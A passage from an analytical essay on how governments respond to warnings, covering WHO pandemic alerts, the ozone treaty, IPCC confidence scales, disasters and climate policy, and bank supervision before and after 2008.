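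On timing alone, the word "pandemic" appears to have been more effective than the formal alarm. The panel found that a strikingly large number of countries took concerted action only in March, after the WHO had used the word. The regulations did not mention it, so it had no legal force, and any effect must have come through publicity. But the WHO chose the word because the virus was spreading and governments were not acting, and that spread was also pushing governments to act. Italy's national lockdown and the first US funding law both came before the WHO used the word on 11 March, so it cannot have caused either.

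Harm close to home fits the timing of government action better. When most governments acted, they already had widespread domestic cases, reports of growing transmission elsewhere, or hospitals filling with very sick patients. Distance seems to have mattered even within a country. Boin and colleagues recall that after the first deaths on the US West Coast, the mayor of New York told residents to keep going to restaurants.

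Deaths at home can't be the whole explanation. New Zealand locked down on 25 March, four days before its first death. By then its government had seen what happened in Italy, the WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic, and dozens of other governments had closed schools and borders. Any of these might have been enough. Governments may have taken their cue from one another, first to wait and then to act, as people did in the smoke-filled room. So much happened within two weeks that these causes can't be separated by their dates, but the dates make it unlikely that the WHO's emergency declaration of 30 January was the main cause.

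### Taiwan, South Korea and the memory of SARS

A few places acted while the signs were still ambiguous. Taiwan was inspecting passengers from Wuhan three weeks before Chinese experts confirmed that the virus spread between people. South Korea approved its first commercial test on 4 February, when it had found fewer than 20 cases. According to an article in The Conversation on the panel's findings, South Korea was one of only a handful of the 28 countries studied that contained the virus early.

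The panel attributes this to the preparations such places had made after earlier outbreaks. After SARS, the worst-hit countries of east and south-east Asia set up clear chains of command for epidemics and moved health protection into new central agencies. Taiwan opened a national command centre in 2004. After Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country's parliament gave health officials wider powers to trace contacts through phone and card records, and regulators gained a fast route for approving tests in an emergency.

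If that is right, the distinction between graded warnings and single alarms only partly holds. SARS and MERS were alarms that led some governments to build agencies that could respond to weak signs years later. It also helped that the first steps caused little disruption. A government that checks passengers from one city can stop the next day if the outbreak comes to nothing, so it can tolerate many false alarms, whereas an unnecessary national lockdown does much more harm.

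Canada doesn't fit this explanation well. SARS killed more than 40 people there, and the country created a national public health agency in 2004. It still took most of its strong measures in mid-March 2020, like its neighbours, so having an agency is evidently not enough. The panel found that responses worked best where it was clear who could decide, where different levels of government coordinated, and where leaders heeded timely scientific advice. Taiwan also had other reasons to act quickly. It is an island with heavy traffic to mainland China, it does not belong to the WHO, and its officials were not inclined to trust reassurances from Beijing. The early responders were few and had several of these advantages, so nobody can say how much of their success was due to the laws passed after SARS and MERS. Some African countries add a little support for the idea that experience helps. Those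 that had faced Ebola, a very different disease, used what they had learned to coordinate their response and find extra health workers quickly.

### Was COVID-19 a focusing event?

Many commentators called the pandemic a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues, who include Thomas Birkland, found that it met only part of Birkland's definition. The pandemic was rare and revealed great harm. But it was not sudden for US policymakers, who had weeks of notice, and it was global rather than confined to one place or community. Officials and the public also learned of it at different times. The US Food and Drug Administration issued emergency testing protocols on 4 January, while wide press coverage began only in February and March.

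The last point is weaker than it looks, because Chinese media reported the outbreak on 31 December and the *New York Times* did so on 6 January, a day before the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention activated its response structure. The public lacked a reason to think the news was important more than it lacked the news itself. Whether the pandemic was sudden also depended on where people were. Washington had weeks of warning, but the pandemic could still come as a shock to staff at a hospital in northern Italy.

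COVID-19 dominated Congress's agenda. DeLeo and colleagues estimate that each standard-deviation increase in cases, about 1.7 million, raised the number of entries in the *Congressional Record* by almost 70%. That estimate is probably too low, because models of this type normally use a logarithmic scale, on which their coefficient of 0.706 means that entries doubled.

Congress also legislated very quickly, passing eleven measures between March and August 2020, including a relief act worth $2 trillion. All of them dealt with the damage as it happened, through testing, sick pay, loans and looser rules for existing programmes, and none changed institutions to prevent another pandemic. The researchers suggest that the crisis itself hindered learning, since members of Congress worked remotely for months, dropped most other business and had fewer chances to talk to one another. They were writing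 during the pandemic and expected reform to follow once it receded. Some reform did follow in December 2022, when Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness.

### One alarm or several

The Emergency Committee that split in January 2020 complained that it could only answer yes or no, and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. With such a level, experts who think a danger is possible but unproven could say so at once, instead of waiting until they agree it is an emergency. Governments could respond with cheap precautions, such as stocking tests and checking travellers. An intermediate alert would also be less embarrassing to issue, which might have helped in 2014.

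One argument against an intermediate alert level is that a single declaration is clearer. In February 2020 many governments misunderstood an alarm with only one level and waited for an unofficial second one, so with several official levels they might wait for the highest. The swine flu phases also showed that an alert scale can rise by its own rules while the disease stays mild. In the Berlin experiments, people made good use of amber warnings when they could check them, but many ignored them when they couldn't. Health agencies can usually check, by testing patients and sequencing viruses, which is a reason to give them an intermediate level. It is less clear that one would help a head of government.

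A single alarm is not always clear. The same type of international emergency declaration has covered both polio, a disease close to eradication, and the new coronavirus that went on to kill millions. Polio has been an international emergency since May 2014, and in March 2026 the responsible committee unanimously advised extending the emergency recommendations for another three months.

When governments reformed the system, they added a level at the top. Berman and Sharma (2024) recount in *The New IHR Amendments 2024* that the WHO's board urged members in January 2022 to consider changing the regulations, while separate talks on a pandemic treaty were under way. The United States proposed an intermediate alert that month, but the final text did not include it. Members adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, creating what the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International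 Health Regulations (IHR)* calls a new warning level, the "pandemic emergency". This is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that is doing, or is at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. The emergency must also require rapid, coordinated international action.

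The new level should prevent a repeat of the confusion over the word "pandemic", and the phrase "high risk" allows the WHO to use it before the worst has happened. It does not help a committee that is unsure whether to declare an emergency at all. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025 (Burci, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, 2026). The United States started the process that led to them but is not bound by them. It formally rejected them on 18 July 2025 (New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025).

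The first big test was an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. On 17 May 2026 the director-general declared an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. WHO (2026) described this as the first time a director-general had declared an international emergency before convening a committee. The committee agreed with both decisions two days later, and they still stood in August (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). So WHO can now move faster than it did in January 2020, at least for a disease it already knows is deadly.

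### Reform and money by 2026

Branswell (2021), in *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts*, reported that the Independent Panel wanted COVID-19 to be a "Chernobyl moment" for pandemic preparedness. In *Transforming or tinkering* (2022), the panel repeated its complaint that change was too slow and too little, and in *No time to gamble* (2024) it still found large gaps in the systems meant to protect people. The amended regulations reached the third rung of the ladder, a binding rule, but entered into force more than five and a half years after the alarm of January 2020. After SARS, a far smaller outbreak, WHO members had overhauled the same regulations by 2005.

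Members also adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it is not yet law. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs made from them. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their output during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. Declaring a pandemic emergency, the new alert level, would then trigger deliveries agreed in advance, which it does not do now. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), negotiators were still working on the annex in November 2026 and hoped to finish by May 2027.

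Some funding for preparedness has followed COVID-19. The WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) counts more than $1.2 billion in grants from the Pandemic Fund, set up with the World Bank, which helped to attract a further $11 billion. The fund supports 67 projects in 98 countries, including laboratories, disease surveillance and staff training. The US relief act of March 2020 was worth about 1,600 times as much as those grants, though the comparison is rough because countries also spend on preparedness at home. The WHO says that governments are already moving money from health to defence.

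## Ozone and climate: slow evidence, a sudden discovery and extreme weather

Governments have far longer to respond to warnings about the atmosphere, which have built up over decades, than to warnings about a pandemic, which build up over weeks. Many people credit the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, to the sudden discovery of a hole over Antarctica. Climate change has no equivalent discovery, but floods, storms and heatwaves draw attention to it, and researchers have tested whether governments do more to cut emissions after such events.

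### Ozone: acting on a hypothesis

In June 1974, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would thin the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation. These gases, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact, where sunlight breaks them up and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions that destroy ozone leave the chlorine free to react again.

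Some governments acted anyway. In 1978, about four years after a purely theoretical warning, the United States banned most CFC sprays, and Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar bans at around the same time. These binding rules were cheap to comply with because manufacturers already had other propellants and many American consumers had stopped buying the sprays. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, foams and solvents, so governments left those uses mostly unregulated, and by the mid-1980s world production of CFCs was growing again.

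Forecasts of ozone loss rose and then fell. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976 and 16.5% in 1979, then at 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. A government that adjusted its policy in proportion to the latest estimate would have been losing interest just as treaty talks produced their first result.

| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1978 | A hypothesis, with no observed loss | Several countries ban CFC sprays |
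| March 1985 | Projected losses have fallen to 2–4% | Vienna Convention, with no required cuts |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic hole | Treaty talks resume the next year |
| September 1987 | Scientists still dispute the cause of the hole | Montreal Protocol, with a 50% cut in CFCs |
| March 1988 | An expert panel blames CFCs | DuPont, the largest producer, promises to stop making them |
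| June 1990 | Further evidence of losses | Members agree to end CFC production by 2000 |
| November 1992 | Further evidence of losses | Rich countries bring the date forward to 1996 |

The Vienna Convention committed its members to cooperate on research. Negotiators had failed to agree on cuts because each side favoured the measure that would cost it least. The United States and its allies had already given up CFC sprays and wanted a worldwide ban on them. The European Community had plenty of spare production capacity and wanted a cap on capacity. The conference asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to reopen talks on binding controls and aim for an agreement in 1987.

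Eight weeks later, on 16 May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Existing models had not predicted such a loss. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors, and the agency's scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared. The software's threshold resembled that of the office that discards weak signs, except that it flagged readings for being too extreme.

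### Did the hole produce the treaty?

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists both the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol as results of the discovery of the ozone hole. The dates rule this out for the Convention. They also weaken the case for the Protocol, since countries had set the timetable for a protocol before they knew about the hole.

Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, wrote in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* that the hole played no part in the talks, which relied on models of the whole atmosphere. Scientists did not yet know what had caused the hole. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected changes in air circulation or the solar cycle. An expedition in 1986 found signs of unusual chlorine chemistry. The best evidence came from aircraft that flew into the hole in August and September 1987 and found high levels of chlorine monoxide exactly where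 ozone was low. The researchers announced their findings on 30 September, two weeks after countries had signed the protocol.

Benedick had some reason to credit diplomacy, but delegates would still have been aware of the ozone hole even though it was not on the agenda. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole made them more willing to accept precautionary cuts. This is plausible but hard to test, because other pressures also encouraged cuts. A new international assessment had drawn attention to renewed growth in CFC emissions, and an environmental group's lawsuit had required the US Environmental Protection Agency to decide by a fixed date whether to regulate them.

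The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, argues that the ozone hole worked as an alarm only because institutions, substitutes and political support were already in place. UNEP had spent years preparing the talks, but the newsletter overstates the case by describing profitable substitutes as ready. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed only in 1986. It then said it could have some within about five years if regulation created a market. So although substitutes helped to produce the treaty, the prospect of a treaty also helped to produce the substitutes.

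The alarm's effect is easier to see after 1987, once scientists had established the cause. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March an international panel organised by NASA blamed CFCs for the hole and reported that ozone was also declining over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 members of the protocol replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. By then the response had reached the top rung of the ladder. The Option Space reports that every country has since ratified the protocol and that the world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

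The gradual warning therefore deserves most of the credit for the early bans and the talks. The discovery of the ozone hole probably helped make the treaty stricter, most clearly once a second, less famous finding explained the hole.

### The IPCC's scale of certainty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization set up in 1988, reviews climate research for governments and issues graded warnings using two formal scales. One rates confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. The other gives the probability of an outcome, in words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The two ratings don't always match. Experts may have little confidence in a finding because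 there are few studies, even if those studies all agree.

The panel's main finding on the cause of global warming climbed this scale for two decades.

| Report | Are humans the main cause of recent warming? | Minimum odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Likely | 2 to 1 |
| 2007 | Very likely | 9 to 1 |
| 2013 | Extremely likely | 19 to 1 |

In 2021 the panel said that human influence had unequivocally warmed the planet. The minimum odds implied by its wording had risen more than ninefold between 2001 and 2013, although only an adverb changed each time. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2013.

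David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to estimate the probabilities that sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. People's answers tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but they were more accurate when the sentences included numerical ranges alongside terms such as "very likely".

The most direct evidence on decision-makers comes from an experiment by Valentina Bosetti and colleagues (2017) with negotiators and other policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference. Participants estimated how much the world would warm by 2100, saw a summary of forecasts from climate models, and estimated again. They gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier opinions. Business students given the same information moved closer to the models. Policymakers moved further when they also saw the individual forecasts behind the summary. Their caution was not necessarily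 a mistake, since some of them may have had good reasons for their earlier opinions. The experiment measured only beliefs, and nobody has shown that moving a finding from "very likely" to "extremely likely" caused any government to adopt a policy.

The timing of climate treaties doesn't settle the question either. Countries adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, two years after the IPCC's first report, and the Paris Agreement in 2015, a year after the IPCC completed its fifth. But governments commission these reports partly to inform treaty talks, so reports and treaties would tend to fall close together even if the reports changed nobody's mind.

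### Do disasters lead to climate policy?

The 85-country study by Nohrstedt and colleagues gives little support to the idea that extreme weather can act as an alarm when gradual evidence is easy to ignore. It found no general link between disasters and better policies for reducing disaster risk. Countries that had unusually frequent or severe disasters in 2007–2011 tended to report slightly less progress afterwards than other countries. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses far above their long-term averages. Chile's score rose by 0.85 on a five-point scale, while Japan's did not change, even though its losses included those from the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

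However, governments scored themselves. A disaster can expose weaknesses that officials had not noticed, so a government might improve its policies and still give itself a lower score. The study also covered disaster preparations, which can include flood defences and warning systems, but not efforts to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

In *Extreme weather and climate policy*, Rowan (2022) tested whether disasters or unusual temperatures led to national, local or international reforms in emissions policy between 1990 and 2018, and found that neither did. According to Concordia University's *Extreme weather events do not lead to policy change* (2022), he looked for reforms within three years of each shock. Major laws can take longer, but he found no response even in measures that governments can adopt fairly easily, such as funding for emissions cuts.

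Politicians often don't publicly connect extreme weather to climate change. *Do politicians pay more attention to climate change* (Valentim, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Valentim, Tim Wappenhans and other colleagues. They collected 260,000 press releases that 68 parties in nine European countries issued between 2010 and 2020, and checked whether parties paid more attention to the environment after deadly storms, floods, fires or extreme temperatures. Only Green parties did, and their interest faded within about a week. Other parties discussed the disasters in terms of emergency relief and recovery. So most of these events reached at least the lowest rung of the ladder as emergencies, but not as warnings about climate change.

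The researchers found that parties still had not raised the subject months later, so respect for the dead probably does not explain their silence. Valentim suggests instead that politicians underestimate public support for climate policy, or worry that its costs will divide voters.

The public's reaction is also weaker than the news coverage might suggest. *How Much do People Care about Climate Natural Disasters?* (2026) found, using three decades of data on more than two million people in 93 countries, that disasters in a region barely affect the happiness of its typical resident. People may still learn from disasters, since they can change their minds about climate change without becoming less happy. But according to UNSW's *Study shows disaster can sway votes but won't deliver climate action* (2026), political identity predicted beliefs about climate change better than any response to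 extreme weather did.

Two studies found that some countries responded to disasters, but neither supports the idea that disasters generally lead to climate policy. *Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Global Warming* (2024) examined 155 countries from 1990 to 2020 and found that governments passed laws to cut emissions after disasters only where they faced the greatest future damage from warming. In The MIT Press Reader's *Do Extreme Weather Events Change Climate Policy?* (2021), the political scientist Lauri Peterson describes a study of 58 countries in which strong democracies became more ambitious after extreme weather, though only briefly. Peterson measured ambition with an index by the non-governmental organisation (NGO) Germanwatch, which surveys climate policy experts from NGOs in each country every year. A disaster might also have affected those experts' opinions. The two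 studies point to different groups of countries, since many strong democracies are in cool regions that expect relatively little damage.

All these comparisons measure whether a country acts more after its own disasters than other countries do, so they would miss it if floods in Pakistan or fires in Australia made every government slightly more willing to act. New Zealand's lockdown, which came before its first death from COVID-19, shows that governments sometimes respond to harm elsewhere.

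### When a worse disaster means less action

*Defocusing disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) offers one reason why alarm may not lead to laws. In their model, a government seeking re-election divides its resources among current consumption, reconstruction and mitigation, which means cutting emissions to reduce future damage. A disaster affects mitigation in two ways. Through the signal channel, voters take the disaster as a sign of more to come, usually overreact, and demand more mitigation. Through the output channel, the disaster destroys income and creates a need for reconstruction, which makes both consumption and mitigation harder to afford.

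In the simplest version of the model, a disaster increases mitigation if

βακθψ > γδK₀

and reduces it if the inequality runs the other way. The left side is the signal. It grows with the weight people put on the future (β), the amount by which mitigation lowers future risk (α), the effect of that risk on the chance of a disaster (κ), the strength of voters' overreaction (θ), and the amount one disaster adds to future risk (ψ). The right side is the loss of output. It grows with the severity of the disaster (δ), the capital exposed to it (K₀), and the rate at which money becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer (γ).

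Severity (δ) appears only on the right side, so the disaster reduces mitigation once δ exceeds βακθψ/γK₀. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the left side is 6 and γK₀ is 40, which puts the threshold at a severity of 0.15. A disaster of severity 0.1 has an output effect of 4, so mitigation rises. At 0.3 the output effect is 12, and mitigation falls even though voters are alarmed. A longer-run version of the model suggests that the shortfall could last a decade, because lost capital takes longer to replace than public alarm takes to fade.

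This result depends on some doubtful assumptions. The simple version assumes that each unit of mitigation reduces the chance of disaster by the same amount, however high voters think the risk is. Raising their estimate of the risk then doesn't directly make another unit more worthwhile, so it is unclear why alarm should increase demand for mitigation as it does in the formula. The left side of the formula also doesn't depend on severity, although a worse disaster should make people more afraid of the next one.

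The July revision, *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (2026), deals with both problems. It assumes that the chance of disaster rises faster as the climate gets more hazardous, so mitigation becomes more valuable when people think the hazard has grown. It also allows greater severity to raise both the value of mitigation and the cost of recovery. It concludes, more cautiously, that a worse disaster may lead to more mitigation or less. The most extreme disasters tend to lead to less if the pressure on resources keeps growing while the benefit of further mitigation levels off.

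To illustrate the idea, Galanis and colleagues compared 16 Western European countries after eight major storms struck within five weeks in early 1990. In the four hardest-hit countries (Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands), the number of disasters that year was more than four standard deviations above the country's average. Concern about global warming rose in every country surveyed and tended to rise most where the damage was greatest relative to the economy. Yet from 1990 to 2000 these four countries had an average of 0.3 fewer mitigation laws than the other twelve, a statistically significant difference.

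That amounts to a shortfall of about 1.2 laws across the four countries combined. No country in the sample had any such law before 1990, so the earlier record cannot show whether the two groups would have followed the same path without the storms. When the researchers lowered the cutoff from four standard deviations to three, which doubled the number of hard-hit countries to eight, the effect was no longer significant. They take this to mean that only extreme shocks reduce mitigation, but it could also mean that the result depends on a few countries. When they reran the analysis as if the shock had come several years later, the estimate became less precise but not much smaller, so the data provide little evidence about whether the storms were responsible.

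The count of laws is also questionable. It includes none from the four countries before 1997, but Finland and the Netherlands introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and Denmark in 1992, which were among the first in the world. Finland's tax began a few weeks before the storms, but Denmark's came after them. The extra losses were also not obviously large enough to hold up lawmaking for a decade. They averaged about 0.12% of national income a year, though Luxembourg lost around 3% in 1990 alone.

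Galanis and colleagues acknowledge much of this. In the April version, they say that the comparison is not a definitive causal test and does not rule out other explanations. In the revision, they say that with only 16 countries it "motivates, rather than tests" the model. The evidence is too weak to show that severe disasters reduce mitigation. The output channel is more believable, since money and officials' time are limited and Congress's response to COVID-19 also went almost entirely into immediate relief.

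The model also suggests that how an alarm comes about matters. The ozone hole frightened people (the signal channel) but did almost no direct damage, such as flooding a town or closing a factory (the output channel). For disasters that do cause such damage, the April version recommends setting aside recovery money in advance so that rebuilding does not use up the prevention budget.

### A danger point that nobody can locate

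Countries also have to act together, and a warning may change whether they can. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with a game in 2012. Students played in groups of ten, and each group could contribute up to 200 chips to a common pool. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each group member. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Players could propose a group target and pledge contributions beforehand, but neither was binding.

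When players knew that the danger point was 150 chips, most groups contributed that much. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the danger point could be anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed. Players still proposed ambitious targets but contributed too little to meet them.

The payoffs explain why. If a group plans to contribute just enough to be safe, a player who holds back one €1 chip saves 95 cents, because the chip would have returned 5 cents. If the danger point is known exactly, holding back that chip costs the player €15. If the danger point could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, holding back one chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, for an expected loss of 15 cents, so each player gains by giving less. With a range of ten chips, the expected loss is €1.50, so it pays to contribute. Contributing stops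 paying off once the range is wider than about 16 chips.

In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range to see what better early warning might achieve. Groups often avoided the disaster when uncertainty was small but almost always failed when it was large, with behaviour changing sharply around a dividing line. With the payoffs above, research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 50 would still leave each player better off holding back, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 would reverse that incentive.

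A graded warning can fail here even if everybody understands it perfectly, because good evidence of a shared danger does not necessarily make it worthwhile for any one party to pay. The students played for small sums as equals, with a single danger point and no way to punish anyone who broke a pledge. Governments differ in wealth and vulnerability, meet repeatedly and can write enforcement into a treaty. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join even though nobody knew how much ozone the world could safely lose.

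## Finance: the crisis of 2007 to 2008 and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

In 2008 and again in 2023, bank supervisors took their strongest measures only after a panic had begun, though they should have been well placed to act on graded warnings. They get new figures every quarter, employ people to read them, and can order a bank to change course without waiting for a new law. Some of their rules even specify in advance the response to a given figure.

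### What officials knew before 2008

Some of the earliest warnings came from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which the world's central banks own. In a 2002 BIS paper, the economists Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe showed that rapid credit growth combined with soaring asset prices had come before many banking crises, even when inflation was low. Borio and William White, the BIS's chief economist, presented a similar argument at the central bankers' annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in 2003.

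Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), spoke at the same meeting on 27 August 2005. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) argued that the way investment managers were paid encouraged them to take hidden risks. A manager who is paid a bonus for beating rivals can beat them by taking a risk that earns a little in most years but loses a huge amount in a rare bad one. If many managers do this at once, a bad year can bring down the financial system.

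Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, replied the same day in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He called Rajan's paper stimulating but defended what he named the "Greenspan doctrine", after the Fed's chairman. The doctrine held that private interest and new technology, in a stable economy, generally make people better off. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper misguided.

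Housing data also supported Rajan's warning. US house prices rose by about 85% between January 2000 and their peak in 2006. Household debt roughly doubled between 2000 and 2007, and by 2005 about one new mortgage in five was subprime, usually meaning that the borrower had a poor credit record.

Officials responded mostly with advice. In 2006 and 2007 US regulators issued guidance telling banks to check that borrowers could afford their payments, but it did not have the force of law. In 1994 Congress had given the Fed power to ban abusive mortgage lending, but the Fed did not adopt broad rules for subprime loans until July 2008, after the subprime market had collapsed.

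The warnings were less clear at the time than they seem now. Rajan's was conditional and had no date. Other economists gave equally earnest warnings that foreigners would stop financing the US trade deficit and the dollar would crash, which did not happen. This partly excuses officials for not predicting the crisis. It is a weaker excuse for not taking precautions, since making lenders verify borrowers' incomes would have cost little even if house prices had kept rising.

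### Why nobody connected the signs

Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, studied transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. They found that members tended to interpret uncomfortable facts positively and treat anomalies as normal. The paper attributes this to the committee's reliance on macroeconomics, which made it hard to see how finance and the rest of the economy were linked. Members knew about foreclosures, the securities that banks had built from mortgages, and the state of the economy, but did not connect them into one account, in which foreclosures would reduce the securities' value and the losses would force banks to stop lending to everybody else.

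An earlier version of the study, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), found that committee members still showed surprisingly little recognition of a serious crisis in December 2007, the month the recession began. But the committee had been worried enough to cut its main interest rate by a percentage point since September. Members also knew that the Fed would eventually publish the transcripts, so some may have kept their worst fears to themselves.

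Other research suggests that the Fed paid little attention to financial risks. According to getAbstract's summary of one study, officials seldom discussed subprime mortgages or complex derivatives at the committee's meetings between 2004 and 2006. An article on the economics site VoxEU reports that a search of 14,253 Fed documents from 1998 to 2008 found only 12 that mentioned Long-Term Capital Management. The near-collapse of this hedge fund in 1998 had alarmed the Fed so much that it organised a rescue by private banks. The Fed acted quickly then, but the episode apparently had little lasting effect on how it thought about risk.

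The IMF did no better, even though Rajan worked there. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) blamed groupthink, intellectual capture, incomplete analysis methods and a general belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. In the summer of 2008, the IMF's managers were still confident that the worst was over. VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama*, an article on the evaluation, says that the IMF's views of the United States matched the Fed's even when strains in housing and finance were evident. Agreement between institutions that share the same models and assumptions provides little extra reassurance.

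These failures differ from that of the imaginary office that discards weak signs. The Fed had plenty of staff who followed housing, banks or derivatives, but somebody had to see that their evidence all concerned the same danger before anyone could add it up.

### From Bear Stearns to Dodd-Frank

In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns, which had invested heavily in mortgages, ran short of cash. Within days the Fed helped finance its sale to JPMorgan Chase and began lending directly to other investment banks. In April, Treasury officials drafted a plan, nicknamed "Break the Glass", for the government to buy bad mortgage assets. They did not send it to Congress, which they thought would reject it.

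Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day, the Fed agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion to prevent its collapse, while the Open Market Committee left interest rates unchanged. The Daily Beast's *Federal Open Markets Committee Was Clueless to Financial Crisis* recounts that members spoke more about inflation than recession. They had some reason to, since oil prices had recently pushed inflation above 5%. Truthdig's *Records Show Federal Reserve Wildly Misunderstood Crisis* adds that the committee's indicators were bad at detecting sudden changes. Early government estimates showed the economy growing in the first half of 2008, partly because statisticians had assumed businesses were still forming at the usual pace.

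The Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad assets. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205, and US share prices fell by almost 9%, so the vote itself became an alarm. The Senate passed a revised bill two days later. The House approved it on 3 October by 263 votes to 171, and President Bush signed it that afternoon, 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy. Members changed their minds partly because of the market's fall and partly because the Senate had added tax breaks and raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000.

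That law paid for a rescue, but laws to prevent another crisis took longer. The main one, the Dodd-Frank Act, became law on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed and nearly five years after Rajan's speech. The 2008 election had given Democrats the presidency and larger majorities in Congress, and they passed the act with very few Republican votes. The panic and the election both helped, and no comparison can separate their effects. But it is hard to believe that Congress would have passed either law because of the housing data alone.

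Dodd-Frank was binding law, but much of it depended on agencies writing further rules. One section, which addressed Rajan's complaint, required regulators to restrict bonuses that encouraged excessive risk. They proposed rules in 2011 and 2016 but had not finalized any when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

### Prompt corrective action

Officials should have less need for an alarm if they have already agreed what to do when a trigger is reached. AI companies' capability thresholds, which tie safeguards to the results of model tests, work the same way, but banking has much longer experience with such triggers.

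In the 1980s US regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, but their losses grew. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take harsher steps as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what shareholders would have left if a bank sold its assets and paid its debts, so it measures how much the bank can lose before depositors' money is at risk. The table simplifies the current rules. A bank must also pass several other capital tests to stay in either of the top two categories.

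| Category | Common equity as a share of risk-weighted assets | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 6.5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4.5% to 6.5% | Bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4.5% | Bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulators must go further, for example by making the bank raise capital or replace managers |
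| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Regulators must normally take over the bank within 90 days |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, assessed the system in 2011. Regulators had used it about ten times as often since the crisis began, but every bank that went through it and then failed still cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of assets, those losses were similar to those from failed banks that had never gone through it. Most regulators and other experts told the GAO that the system nevertheless had benefits, such as encouraging banks to raise capital and making closures more orderly.

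Capital, however, is a late indicator. A bad loan reduces a bank's capital only when the bank recognises the loss, which may be years after it made the loan. The trigger therefore resembles the strict alarm in the Berlin experiments in giving few false alarms, but it may go off too late to save much of the bank.

The GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers based on risky practices, such as growing too fast or depending on unstable funding. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), the agencies set up a working group but decided not to ask Congress for such triggers. Dodd-Frank had separately required the Fed to write early-intervention rules for large bank holding companies, based on forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Fed proposed them in 2012 but never finalised them.

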